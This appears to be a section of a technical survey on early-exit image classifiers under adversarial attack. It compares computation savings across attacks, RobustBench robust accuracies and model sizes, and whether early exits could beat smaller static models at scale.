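Early exits help most when images arrive one at a time, as they do on many phones and cameras. If an image exits early, the device also doesn't have to read the later layers' weights from memory, which may save time and energy that a FLOP count doesn't include.

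The saving also changes with the inputs. Hu and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained ResNet-38 under several attacks:

| Attack | Computation saved |
|---|---|
| WRM | 34.0% |
| Random weighting of the exits' losses | 28.8% |
| PGD | 27.2% |
| FGSM | 24.9% |

This network's accuracy was 83.8% both with and without WRM, so the 34.0% saving is probably close to the saving on clean images. None of these attacks was designed to slow the network down. With ordinary training, the network saved 63% under PGD but only 17% under FGSM, probably because PGD makes exits wrong with high confidence, while FGSM's single step often leaves their confidence low.

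A static network saves the same amount in every row. An operator who compares it with an early-exit network using only one of these figures could misjudge the benefit of exits by several points.

### The most robust models today

Early-exit studies on CIFAR-10 mostly report robust accuracies between 40 and 55%. The leading model on RobustBench, the very large Wide ResNet from Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, so this model ranks above the MeanSparse model, which has a higher AutoAttack score.

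The ranking lists each model's architecture but not its computation, so the sizes and computation figures in the next table come from counting the operations in each architecture's layers. The same method gives about 5.2 GFLOPs for Chen and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10. All four models were trained on synthetic images as well as the original ones.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs | Best known robust accuracy |
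|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 | 0.55 | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 5.2 | 67.73% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 | 11.5 | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 53 | 73.71% |

The smallest of these is more robust than nearly every early-exit network in the literature, and needs about as much computation as the ResNet-18s that several studies used. The main difference is that it was trained on 100 million synthetic images, but extra data isn't the only reason. Xu and colleagues' early-exit WideResNet-34-10 had 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while RobustBench lists the same architecture with one output at 58.04% without extra data. This 11-point gap is far larger than any difference between early exits, pruning and experts.

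Early-exit networks could use the same training methods, which would probably raise their scores. But better training could help a small static network more than an early exit that shares its layers with other exits, so the comparison between schemes might change.

RobustBench includes two compressed models and no early-exit network. The better of the two is a pruned WideResNet-28-10 with 57.14% robust accuracy, about two points below an uncompressed network of the same architecture from the year before. The benchmark requires deterministic predictions and gradients that are generally not zero, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench*. An early-exit network with confidence thresholds could meet both requirements. AutoAttack alone would be a poor test of such a network, but the benchmark also accepts results from attacks designed for a specific model.

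The ranking may not include the latest progress, since Bunzel found in July 2026 that all 98 of its robust CIFAR-10 models dated from 2018 to 2024. Their average robust accuracy was 53.4%, so early-exit networks are closer to a typical model from those years than to a leading one.

On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the best model in Croce and colleagues' tables is a Swin-L, a vision transformer with about 200 million parameters and 59.68% robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that a ViT-g, a transformer with about a billion parameters, substantially exceeded the previous records. NEO-KD's early-exit network reached about 32% robust accuracy on ImageNet, with a limit of only 2/255.

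### Would the savings carry over to large models?

A smaller static model is an alternative to early exiting. Among the leading CIFAR-10 models, moving from WideResNet-94-16 to WideResNet-82-8 cuts both computation and the number of weights by 78%, and lowers robust accuracy by 2.1 points. An attacker cannot undo the saving, because a static model does the same computation for every input.

Suppose someone added an exit to the largest model after 10% of its computation. To match the smaller model's cost, a share $p$ of images would have to stop there, with

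$$0.10\,p + 1.00\,(1-p) \le 0.22$$

which requires $p$ to be at least 0.87. The network would also have to lose less than 2.1 points of robust accuracy. Hu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-38 is far from this, since its images spread out over the exits and its average computation was 73% of the backbone's.

Large models may do better, for two reasons. The WideResNet-94-16 classifies 93.7% of clean images correctly, about ten points more than the ResNet-38, so it may be confident about more of them. An exit after 10% of its computation would also use as much computation as a full WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 67.73%. But that exit could be much weaker than the WideResNet-28-10, because the early layers of a large network are not a complete small network.

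Early exits may help more on ImageNet, because smaller static models lose more robustness there. Croce and colleagues list four sizes of a ConvNeXt with a modified first stage. The largest, with about 200 million parameters, has 57.70% robust accuracy. A version less than half that size has 56.14%, and the smallest, with about 29 million parameters, has 49.46%. An early-exit network that used as little computation on average as the smallest model and kept most of the largest model's robustness would be a real improvement.

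Training such a network from scratch would take a lot of compute. The two Wide ResNets from Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images, and max-average training would add an attack on every exit. A first test could use less compute by freezing a published robust model and training only the added exits, as Hong and colleagues did with an adversarially trained VGG-16. The final exit would keep its known robustness, and the experiment would measure how many images the early exits can classify before the complete network becomes less robust than a smaller model that uses the same average compute.
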